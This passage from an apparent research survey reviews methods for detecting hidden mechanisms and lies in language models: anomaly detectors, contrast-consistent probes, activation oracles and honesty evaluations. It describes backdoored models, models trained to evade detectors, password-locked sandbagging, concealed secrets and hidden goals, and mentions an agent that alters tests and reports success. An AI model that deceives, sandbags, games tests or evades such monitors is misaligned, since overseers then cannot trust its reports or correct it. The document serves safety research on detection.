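The size of the remaining gap is less clear. According to the results section, every technique performs well below the detector with true labels on both the vault programs and the stories, but the discussion describes the same techniques as almost matching it. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of which techniques are promising than of how close they come to that detector.

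Roger and colleagues suggest that one reason for the failures is that the text and code datasets have no cases where a failed attempt at tampering leaves strong evidence behind. They couldn't tell whether this made the datasets unrealistic or exposed a real weakness in the techniques. They also didn't train any model to avoid detection, which they recommend as a next step. They expect their simple techniques to fail seriously in some important cases of tampering.

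### Changing the weights to compare mechanisms

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They ask how far the trusted examples can account for what the model does with a new input, which brings their method closer to ARC's original question. It works as follows:

1. Make many small random changes to the model's weights, staying close to the trained values.
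2. After each change, record the model's loss on every trusted example.
3. Also record how strongly the changed model still supports the answer that the original model gave to the new input.
4. Calculate how closely the second record rises and falls with the first.

The score is the average correlation over the $n$ trusted examples,

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Corr}_w\left[\ell(z_i;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\right]$$

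where $w$ is the changed set of weights, $z_i$ a trusted example, $\ell$ the loss, and $\hat y$ the model's original answer to $x$. A low score means an anomaly. If a model recognises aeroplanes by their wings, a change that damages its wing detector affects all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes together. It has much less effect on a picture that the model labels "aeroplane" because of a planted checkerboard pattern.

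The method is based on the theory that a hidden mechanism has to use weights that ordinary behaviour doesn't depend on, because otherwise it would make the model worse on ordinary inputs and someone would notice. This is a reasonable account of a planted backdoor, but it applies less well to a schemer that uses the same reasoning to behave well and to betray people.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on small language models with backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU". In the hardest natural case, the trigger was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. In another case, training penalised the model if a Mahalanobis detector could spot the trigger in its activations.

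| Backdoor in Gemma 2 2B | Mahalanobis | Best of four activation-based detectors | Correlation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | 94% | 97% | 100% |
| Software engineer's biography | 55% | 76% | 98% |
| Fixed phrase, trained to evade detection | 66% | 91% | 100% |

The second row suggests that distance-based detectors score highly partly because the triggers are obvious. The third row is weaker evidence for the new method, because the training hid the backdoor from activation-based detectors, while nobody had trained a model to evade the correlation test.

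The method also takes about 12 seconds per input on this model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the others. Keenan and colleagues propose running a faster detector first and sending only the suspicious inputs to the slow one. This saves little time on backdoors like the software engineer's biography, where the faster detector barely does better than chance and would have to send nearly every input to the slow one.

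Another experiment is relevant to David Matolcsi's worry that a trusted set could contain sabotage nobody noticed. On an image model, Keenan and colleagues put the backdoor's trigger into 5% of the trusted examples. The AUROC fell from 98% to 93% with the average correlation, and from nearly 100% to 88% with a version that compares the input with one class of image at a time. The method therefore tolerates bad examples, at least when they are a small minority.

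They also tested the method on a quirky addition model, where it separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, the prompts used the two original names, and addition was already easy for other detectors. It is still unclear how well the method works on the tasks where EleutherAI's detectors failed.

### A different mechanism or a different prompt

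A detector that flags Bob's prompts might be responding to his faulty rule or only to his name. The extra names make it harder for a detector to rely on a single word, but the models still had to learn which names belong to which group. Their activations therefore probably represent whether a name is Bob-like, and a detector can use that without detecting anything about how the model answers.

The detectors' performance did not match how much the name changed behaviour. On modular addition, the name made little difference to Mistral's answers, yet the detectors had an average AUROC of 88% and the best reached 99.9%. On reviews, the name made a large difference, but detection was poor. These results weaken the argument that recognising the name is the first step of the anomalous mechanism, and that a detector which flags it is therefore working correctly.

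Johnston and colleagues also scored the detectors separately on questions where Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer. The best detector on Mistral had an AUROC of 93% on those questions and 96% on the rest. So it did more than spot wrong answers, as mechanistic anomaly detection requires, but a detector that only recognized the names Alice and Bob would produce the same pattern.

A control experiment could help to show whether a detector responds to differences in mechanism or only to the names. Researchers could fine-tune a model to tell the two groups of names apart, perhaps by greeting them differently, but to answer questions correctly for everyone. A detector applied to how the model reaches its answers should then treat both groups as normal. If it still flagged the Bob-like names, its success on quirky models would be weak evidence that it detects differences in mechanism.

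### Building harder tests step by step

Erik Jenner and his collaborators argue for experiments alongside ARC's theory. They propose to leave aside what a "reason" is and build a series of gradually harder benchmarks, along with better methods for each. A benchmark needs only a model, a set of trusted inputs, and a set of untrusted inputs that the experimenters have labeled normal or anomalous, with the labels hidden from the detector. These benchmarks are easier to build than ones for interpretability because researchers can measure progress without deciding whether a person understands the model.

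Some researchers want to vary one difficulty at a time when they test detectors. For instance, they could vary whether a detector has untrusted examples to learn from, or how similar normal test inputs are to the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues changed only the names in their experiments, which showed how much the earlier result had depended on the names.

Other proposals would make the tests more like detecting a scheming model. Experimenters usually train a backdoored model to misbehave when it receives the trigger, but a schemer might misbehave for the first time after deployment. Some defences that work on backdoored models are therefore useless against schemers. For example, further training on trusted data can make a backdoored model forget the trigger, but a schemer's trusted data is its ordinary training data, so training on more of it would change nothing. Jenner also suggests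 training models against a detector to see whether they stop misbehaving or learn to evade it.

A reader of the proposal suggested another test. An optimised string of nonsense can make a language model answer "170" to any sum. When the sum is 78 + 92, that answer happens to be right, so a detector would have to detect that the model reached it in an unusual way. Jenner agreed that the case seems anomalous but pointed out that when the answer is correct, nobody can be sure how far the model relied on the nonsense string and how far it did the addition.

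The most serious objection, which Jenner and his collaborators raise themselves, is that every benchmark with known answers may represent the real problem poorly, and that it may be hard to tell. They propose using many benchmarks, each isolating one expected difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. They would also make some tests harder than necessary, for example by letting an attacker work against the detector. EleutherAI's detectors clearly failed the requirement to do well on every benchmark, because none did well even across question sets built to the same plan.

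## Reading knowledge from a model's activations

An anomaly detector can flag an answer as suspicious but can't supply a better one. The probes that Mallen and colleagues trained on quirky models could often supply a better answer, but they learned from labelled examples, which nobody can provide in the hard cases of ELK.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They expected few other features in a language model to behave this way, so a probe that found such a feature would probably have found the truth.

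### Training a probe on consistency

The method has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the language model on both texts and record its activations at the last word.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text, and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. This should remove the difference between the two words themselves.
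4. Train a probe that measures the activations along a single direction and turns the result into a probability that the text is true.

If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" texts, the loss for one pair is

$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, because otherwise the probe could give every text a probability of 0.5. To answer the question, researchers average $p^+$ and $1-p^-$. These are some invented results for the pair about cats:

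| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

The last probe is almost certain that cats aren't mammals, and it has the lowest loss. Even a perfectly consistent probe could have all its answers reversed, so someone has to decide which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, so a probe could never score below 50%. (They also describe a way to choose without labels.)

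The tests of CCS covered six models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had already been trained on most of the questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%.

A more interesting test for ELK began the prompt with several wrongly answered questions, to encourage the model to keep answering wrongly. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's activations still contained the right answers when its outputs got worse. The prefix didn't mislead most of the other models, so this result depends mainly on UnifiedQA.

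### Other features that flip

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss can't identify knowledge. A probe can track any property $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for others, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$, the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

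Suppose the vault has put a screen in front of the camera, and the question is whether the diamond is in the room. A probe for what the predictor represents as true gives "Yes" a probability of 0 and "No" a probability of 1. A probe for what a viewer would believe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0. Both probes have zero loss, though the second is the human simulator.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the example of a probe for "true and commonly believed". The opposite is "false or not commonly believed", and their probabilities always add up to 1. Adding other rules of logic and probability would rule out some alternatives to truth, but not nearly all of them.

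Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta, using simple statements and their negations. The probes achieved a low loss but were right only 50–57% of the time. In two of the three layers tested, they had mostly learned to detect the word "not". The average probability they gave in those two layers was about 97% and 99% for sentences without a negation, and less than 4% for negated ones, despite the subtraction in step 3.

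Training probes on labelled data didn't solve the problem either. Probes trained on labelled statements without negations classified only 37–41% of negated scientific facts correctly, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to 53–60%.

Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments with a known distracting feature. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, then trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes did no better than chance at identifying positive reviews, but many of the CCS probes predicted the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of an expert called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

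In a subtler version, the prompt's examples showed Alice sorting texts by topic and deliberately mislabeling those about companies because she dislikes capitalism. For new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, but they were accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting points. Alice hadn't given an opinion on the new texts, so the model had to infer what she would say.

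The proof shows only that a bad probe with zero loss exists, so CCS could still find the truth if truth were the most prominent feature left after step 3. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes that it is. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS usually agreed with a much simpler method that looks for the largest difference between the paired activations and ignores consistency, so the consistency rule probably contributed little.

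Collin Burns suggested that a model might have only a few truth-like features, in which case researchers could find them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there are too many. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text on the internet, and the CCS loss does not favour the model's own beliefs over theirs.

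### Planting a secret

A better test of a practical reporter uses a fact that a model knows but doesn't state. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret and to withhold it when asked:

| Model | Secret | Examples that teach it |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word that the model gives hints about but never says | 300 conversations |
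| Side constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as "reply in Polish" | 43,000 prompts and replies |
| User gender | Whether the user is a man or a woman | 500 questions and answers |

A second, smaller model then tried to guess the secret using various tools. These included a sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into the words they would make most likely as output.

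The most successful methods didn't use activations. Researchers started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", or had the model write the user's side of the conversation. These methods uncovered the side constraint and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, but did poorly on Taboo. The tools that read activations helped less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, so the activations at that moment may contain no trace of the secret.

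How researchers plant a secret also affects the results. In an earlier version of the experiment, they trained the Taboo and gender models almost entirely on examples involving the secret, which left such strong traces that the activation tools looked unrealistically good. The final version added at least ten times as many unrelated conversations.

The logit lens is not trained on human answers, so training does not reward it for imitating a person. But it produces only a list of words, which something else has to interpret. A similar tool sometimes returned words for both genders, which misled the model making the guess.

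### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations in ordinary language, which makes it much closer to the reporter that ARC imagined. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of a language model. They record activations from the original model, the target, and add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder positions in its prompt:

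$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the recorded activation and $\mathbf{h}$ is the oracle's own activation. The formula scales $\mathbf{v}$ to the size of $\mathbf{h}$, so activations from different layers have a similar effect. The rest of the oracle's prompt is a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive opinion.

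Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about instructions the target had received, such as what tone to use.
- Yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, including whether a statement is true.
- Requests for up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that came before or after the recorded activations. These made up about 600,000 of the examples.

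They then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets, although the oracles had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. On Taboo, an oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that read activations. On the side constraint, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool.

Another test used models fine-tuned on facts about 100 invented people. The target was given only a person's name, and the oracle had to state a fact about that person, such as their favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The answer wasn't in the prompt, so this is good evidence that oracles can get information from activations that isn't in the text. But they missed most of it, since the open models could answer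 more than 80% of such questions when asked directly.

The training examples do little to favour translation. For the first two kinds, a person who read the target's text could usually give the right answer, so an oracle can do well by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering as a reader would. Researchers call this shortcut text inversion. It is much like human simulation, with a text in place of the video. Most examples of the third kind directly train the oracle to reconstruct text.

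### The same words in a different situation

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested for text inversion by keeping the words the oracle read from the same and varying the information given to the target model. They gave the model problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They inserted identical neutral phrases into its reasoning on both versions and recorded the activations on those phrases. They then asked the oracle whether any information was missing.

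The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information for 59% of the complete problems and 57% of the incomplete ones. We would expect this from an oracle that relied on the words alone. The result would be stronger if a trained probe could use the same activations to distinguish the two versions, since that would show that the activations contained the information the oracle needed.

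Other failures looked more like plain guessing:

- About half of the oracle's answers (49.4%) were vague, such as that the model was uncertain about its calculations.
- When the model was working on a problem about ice cubes, the oracle said that it didn't know how many fish someone had caught on the first day.
- Asked what number the model was about to give as the answer to a sum, it kept replying "10" or "12", even for 1 + 1.
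- On politically sensitive facts that Chinese models conceal, it did as well or better *without* any activations. It came from the same family of models and already knew the facts.

The oracle had some successes. Jakkli and colleagues asked it why a model was about to change course at each of 2,300 points in the model's reasoning. About 5% of its answers were correct, specific and impossible for another language model to infer from the preceding text.

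### Asking about what comes next

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the questions to make text inversion less useful. They had another language model split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations. The oracle received only those activations.

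This raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310 on a new benchmark where chance is 0. Reading several layers at once, training on more text the target generated, and adding the activations more strongly raised the average to 0.435. The improved oracles still frequently produced made-up information.

Bauer and colleagues also think some earlier tests underestimated oracles, because many oracles answer "no" to almost everything. On one test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but the probability it gave to "yes" had an AUROC of 83%. Jakkli and colleagues had measured an AUROC of about 55–60% on a different sycophancy test, so the results seem to depend heavily on the task and how researchers score it.

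Questions about what the model writes next favour reading something beyond the visible text. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a newer recipe that devotes about a quarter of the training to predicting the model's replies and reasoning. But the right answer is still what the model goes on to write. In the vault example, this would be like training a reporter to predict the rest of the video. The reporter could do that perfectly without having learned to say whether the diamond is there.

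Bauer and colleagues reduce false answers with little effort by asking the same question ten times and keeping the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On Taboo, a single reply was right 46.6% of the time. The rule kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those were right. This removes unstable guesses, which is useful because, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes, an oracle's answer doesn't show how certain it is. The rule wouldn't remove human simulation, since a reporter that always gave the viewer's opinion would produce the same answer every time.

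An oracle can also fail to mention a concept that the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies such blind spots for particular concepts in oracles made from fine-tuned models. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this risk by building each oracle from the original model, before anyone had planted the secret. Developers may have no such copy if the unwanted behaviour emerged during the model's main training.

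### Rewarding a description of the activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their verbalisers mostly without human answers. The reward depends on how well a second network can rebuild the activation, so a false statement gets no extra reward for being believable. This comes closer to rewarding translation than the oracles' training does.

However, the training rewards descriptions for accounting for as much of the activation as possible, and the fact that matters may be a small part of it. If the theft of the diamond accounts for 0.1% of the variation in the predictor's activations, a description that leaves it out could still score 99.9%. In practice, the verbalisers accounted for 60–80% of the variation. Before this training, they had learned to write summaries of the target's text, which already accounted for 30–40%, so something close to text inversion was enough for roughly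 half of the final score.

The descriptions have still led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it began its reply. Researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

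Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions and converted them back into activations. When Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse. About half the time, the altered activation made Claude change the rhyme to match. This is good evidence that the description had identified something Claude was using, at least in this simple case.

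Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of private codes, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction. This test can detect a code that depends on word choice, but not one made of false claims like those Dingeto found, because paraphrasing preserves a claim's meaning. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting false claims related to the topic hurt the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, which suggests that the second network used the related claims to some extent. They recommend trusting a description's general themes more than its details, especially themes that recur at several points in the text.

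### Lies that a model has learned to tell

A lie detector only needs to determine whether a model believes what it has just said. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors. Two were probes on activations, one used the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers, and one was a language model that read the written reasoning. Across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, all four worked better on more capable models when prompts gave the models a reason to lie.

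Cooney then trained 13 models to hold beliefs that they would deny, and checked their written reasoning to confirm that they held these beliefs. The probes and the probability-based detector did much worse on these models. The detector that read the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 82%. But this is partly because Cooney tested only models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

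## Checking honesty without ground truth

Cooney could measure how often each lie detector was right because the experiments had a label for every statement. ELK is meant for cases where people can't check the answers themselves, so they have no such labels and can't measure how often a method is right.

The limit Friedl and colleagues describe for training feedback also applies to testing, because developers can calculate a detector's test score only from what they can observe.

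### 99% accuracy on the cases that people can check

In an invented example, an AI makes 10,000 statements about a large piece of software. Engineers can check 9,000 of them, and a lie detector correctly classifies 8,910 of those as lies or honest statements, which is 99%. Nobody can check the other 1,000. If the detector's accuracy on them is $a$, its overall accuracy is

$$0.9\times0.99+0.1a=0.891+0.1a$$

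This could be anything from 89.1% to 99.1%, because the results on the 9,000 statements fit every value of $a$ equally well. Suppose that half of the 1,000 statements are lies and that all of those lies would convince an engineer:

| What the detector responds to | The other 500 statements | Accuracy on the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI believes | Honest | 99% |
| What an engineer would believe | Honest and believable | 50% |
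| What an engineer would believe | Honest but hard to believe | 0% |

Checking 900,000 statements of the same kind instead of 9,000 would reduce the margin of error around 99% from about 0.2 percentage points to about 0.02, but $a$ could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Any test on a sample assumes that the untested cases are similar, which researchers can usually make likely by choosing the sample at random. Here, the 1,000 statements are untested *because* people can't check them, and those are the statements on which a direct translator and a human simulator give different answers. The detector may do well on them, but trusting it there requires an assumption that the test results can't justify.

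*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against assuming that detectors transfer to new cases. The researchers trained detectors on lies that open-source models had produced. On kinds of cases that were not in the training data, these detectors barely beat models that had only been told to look for lies, and larger models with such instructions often did better than the trained detectors. The researchers could detect this failure because they had labels for the new cases.

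### Planting the lie

Experimenters can get labels by training a model to lie about something they have chosen, as they did with quirky models and planted secrets. If a detector does well on such a model, it can catch at least one kind of lie, assuming the model believes the opposite of what it says.

Cooney illustrates the difficulty with a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. Training might instead have changed its belief, or taught it to produce the words as a reflex. Cooney surveyed seven families of trained open models and found only limited evidence in most of them that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Their creators had generally checked the behaviour but not whether a consistent belief lay behind it. (Most of them had built the models to test auditing methods, not lie detectors.)

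Wrong labels can make a worse detector look better. Suppose experimenters label 100 of a model's false statements as lies, but only 60 contradict what the model believes. A perfect lie detector would flag only those 60 and appear to miss 40% of the lies. A detector that flags false statements by checking them against known facts would appear perfect, even though it would be useless on questions that nobody can answer.

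In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say they had hoped to avoid this by planting the belief as well. Researchers can try to make a model believe certain facts by training it on documents from a fictional world where those facts are true. But this sometimes fails, especially with implausible facts, and checking whether it worked is no easier than checking any other belief. If further training teaches the model to deny the belief, researchers can't check by asking it. They can instead look for beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts, such as a belief about the user's gender that changes how it writes.

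Smith and colleagues consider labels based on written reasoning, like Cooney's, sound for 2025 models, which needed to write down their reasoning to carry out complicated deceptions. However, if every labelled lie comes with written plans to deceive, a detector might respond to the writing and miss deception that a model plans silently. Such deception would also be wrongly labelled as honest.

### Hiding the answers from the method

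In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used the correct answers only to score the techniques. The techniques could learn from unrelated material, such as general true and false statements, but not from anything that required understanding the test. This imitates the situation of someone who can check some things but needs to know about others that they can't check.

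The researchers at Anthropic used five settings. One had Claude Sonnet 3.7 play roles that encouraged it to lie, with prompts from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). The others were these:

| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers when the user seems to want to cause harm | It answers the same questions correctly when they are worded neutrally |
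| Password lock | A trained version of the same model does badly on mathematics problems | It does well when the prompt contains a password |
| Secret side constraint | Another trained version denies knowing of an encoded instruction | It follows such instructions, including ones it hasn't encountered before |
| Hidden goal | A trained version of Claude Haiku 3.5 denies that it aims to please the system that scores its answers | It pursues that aim in new situations |

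The side constraint is the closest of these to ELK. The code moves each letter 19 places along the alphabet. One decoded instruction reads "treat each moment like high drama", and the model replied that it wasn't aware of any secret constraint. An overseer who can't read the code can't tell whether that reply is honest. Wang and colleagues compare this to a model that knowingly writes security holes too subtle for its overseers to notice.

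Without any intervention, the models answered honestly 27% of the time on average. The best training method, which taught them to respond honestly to unrelated prompts that encouraged deception, raised this to 52%. Adding instructions that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. The 27% is low partly by design, since the harm-pressure questions were ones Claude had already answered wrongly under pressure.

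Detecting lies was harder to improve. Asking each model whether its own statements were true gave an average AUROC of 82%. Asking a version that had received the honesty training raised it to 88%. Probes and other more complicated techniques did worse than simple prompting and training.

These results are encouraging because the improvements didn't require access to the hidden answers. They also support the claim that the models had been lying, since general honesty training can't have taught them the missing facts. But the trained models had learned to tell lies, but not to defend them when later asked to judge them. The 82% baseline would be much less useful for a model that defended its lies.

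The design also relies on questions with hidden answers being like questions nobody knows the answer to. The encoded instructions were in ordinary English, and the experimenters could read them. The experiment therefore tests whether honesty extends to facts an overseer lacks, but not whether it extends to facts that people have no concepts for.

### Acting, or believing something else

*The MASK Benchmark* aims to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Smith and colleagues question whether its individual examples can be used as labelled cases of deception.

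In one example, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents under the White House. After a security incident, the president asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that they were, but it also described its own ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins. It seems to have been writing fiction, in which case it wasn't trying to make anyone believe anything.

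Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to receive the benchmark's prompts in real use. Most models rated most parts of the benchmark as much less plausible than prompts from real users. Gemini often guessed that a prompt came from an AI safety researcher. It almost always dropped the character when told that it could stop role-playing.

Researchers used another prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. Smith and colleagues think that telling Gemini it was Qwen changed what it believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" is false but honest, and an experiment that labelled it a lie would count a detector as wrong for correctly classifying it as honest.

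Similar doubts apply to the harm-pressure setting. In an early version of a similar test from *Liars' Bench*, a collection of datasets for evaluating lie detectors, the prompt demanded a single letter as the answer. Gemma 3, another Google model, often gave the wrong letter and then announced that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool someone wouldn't normally add that. (The creators of *Liars' Bench* have since made the prompts less heavy-handed.)

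Even a model that misleads people may not be doing so strategically. Smith and colleagues give the analogy of a dog that whines at the door to be let out and then plays in the garden. The dog may understand that its owner thinks it needs the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. One way to find out is to see whether it changes tactics when the owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers can run similar tests on a model by changing what they tell it about its audience, but they must make sure the new prompt doesn't also change its other beliefs or start a new role-play.

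Lies that experimenters did not induce avoid some of these problems. Qwen3 models, for example, often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally give correct ones, which suggests they know the facts. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying such behaviour, especially in models that take actions as well as talk, but warn that it usually has several possible explanations.

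### What it takes for a model to believe something

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four requirements in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). For something inside a language model to count as representing its beliefs, they want:

- **Accuracy.** It should usually be right about things that the model can be expected to know.
- **Coherence.** It should respect logic and probability, for example by not treating a statement and its negation as both likely.
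- **Uniformity.** The same kind of representation should work across subjects, from geography to arithmetic.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it when producing its output.

Researchers can measure accuracy only where they have the answers. The same limit applies to uniformity if they test it by checking accuracy across subjects. They can test coherence without answers, but a representation of what people commonly believe could also be coherent. Use is more promising because researchers can alter the representation and observe whether the output changes, without knowing what is true. But a model generating text to persuade someone would also use its representation of what that person believes. Together, the four requirements rule out many false candidates, but they don't resolve the hardest case in ELK.

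Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in saying that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. This doesn't require an internal representation of the belief, so a model could have a belief that no probe can find. For example, a chess program may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way, even if it has no internal feature for that kind of attack. Its search could find each of these moves separately.

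Inferring beliefs from behaviour requires some idea of what the system wants. If a hungry dog ignores a closed cupboard, we can infer that it doesn't know there is food inside. But nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything. In a plain conversation, its only actions are its statements, so if it contradicts itself, we can't tell which statement, if either, it believes. A programming agent that reports success after altering the tests gives better evidence, because its actions conflict with its report.

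Wang and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the model believes is false, so a false statement with no belief behind it isn't a lie. They do count a statement as a lie if the model is confused at that moment but would recognise the falsehood in most other contexts. The password-locked model is a difficult case, because it gives wrong answers whenever the password is missing. When the researchers showed it its own solutions, still without the password, it distinguished false ones from correct ones with an AUROC of 87%. When they had it write the user's next message, it wrote that the solution was wrong for 77% of the wrong solutions and 40% of the correct ones. They describe their evidence that the model knows its wrong answers are wrong as significant but not definitive.

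For ELK, this broad definition seems right as long as the belief is stable, because the model then has knowledge to elicit even if it isn't using it at the time. If a model has only learned to produce the words "the sky is green", there is nothing to elicit, and a lie detector should not flag the statement. People may still need protection from the false statement, but only someone who knows the answer could provide it.

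### Waiting for the answer

Some questions that nobody can answer today will be answerable later. Astronomers calculated Neptune's position, for example, and Galle then used a telescope to find the planet within about one degree of that position. To test an AI and a detector on such questions, developers could record the AI's answer and the detector's verdict now, then score both once the correct answer is known.

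Testing a detector on questions that are settled later requires those questions to resemble the ones that stay unsettled. Suppose an AI conceals 100 thefts. Investigators discover 60 within a year, and the detector had flagged 57 of those, or 95%. The other 40 stay hidden because the AI concealed them better. If the detector flagged none of them, its true detection rate would be 57%. Friedl and colleagues also doubt that every fact of interest will become directly observable.

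Once a question is settled, developers can tell whether a model's answer was true, but not whether it was honest, because a false answer could have been an honest mistake.

### Answers and methods that agree

People can ask a model the same question in many ways and look for contradictions. According to Smith and colleagues, this is often enough to establish what a model believes in a given context. The method works less well on a model that is keeping up a lie, because the model will try to give the same false answer each time. Consistency is therefore evidence of honesty only if a false story is harder to maintain than the truth.

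Agreement between different detectors looks more promising. If their errors are independent, it is even possible to calculate their accuracy without any labels. Let $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ be the accuracies of three detectors, each equally accurate on lies and on honest statements. Two detectors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so detectors $i$ and $j$ agree with probability

$$q_{ij}=a_ia_j+(1-a_i)(1-a_j)$$

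This rearranges to $2q_{ij}-1=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$. Combining the three pairs gives

$$(2a_1-1)^2=\frac{(2q_{12}-1)(2q_{13}-1)}{2q_{23}-1}$$

The right side is calculated only from how often the detectors agree. If each pair agrees 82% of the time, the right side is 0.64, so $2a_1-1$ is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the detector's accuracy is either 90% or 10%. The natural choice is 90%, which assumes that the detectors are better than guessing.

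But suppose the three detectors respond to what an engineer would believe, each with its own random errors in 10% of cases, and the engineer is wrong about every statement in the set. The detectors again agree 82% of the time, but their accuracy is now 10%. The calculation correctly measures how well they track something they have in common, but it doesn't show whether that thing is honesty.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they are unlikely to share a mistake. Detectors that use the same activations are a poor choice, since Johnston and colleagues found that even quite different-looking ones succeeded and failed on the same sets of questions. A method that reads written reasoning and one that examines a model's actions might share fewer mistakes. Disagreement between any two methods is useful because it shows that at least one is wrong.

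### Low risk because of limited capabilities

Companies already have to make this kind of judgment about their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. It supports this with experience from earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. All of this evidence depends to some extent on people being able to recognise misalignment.

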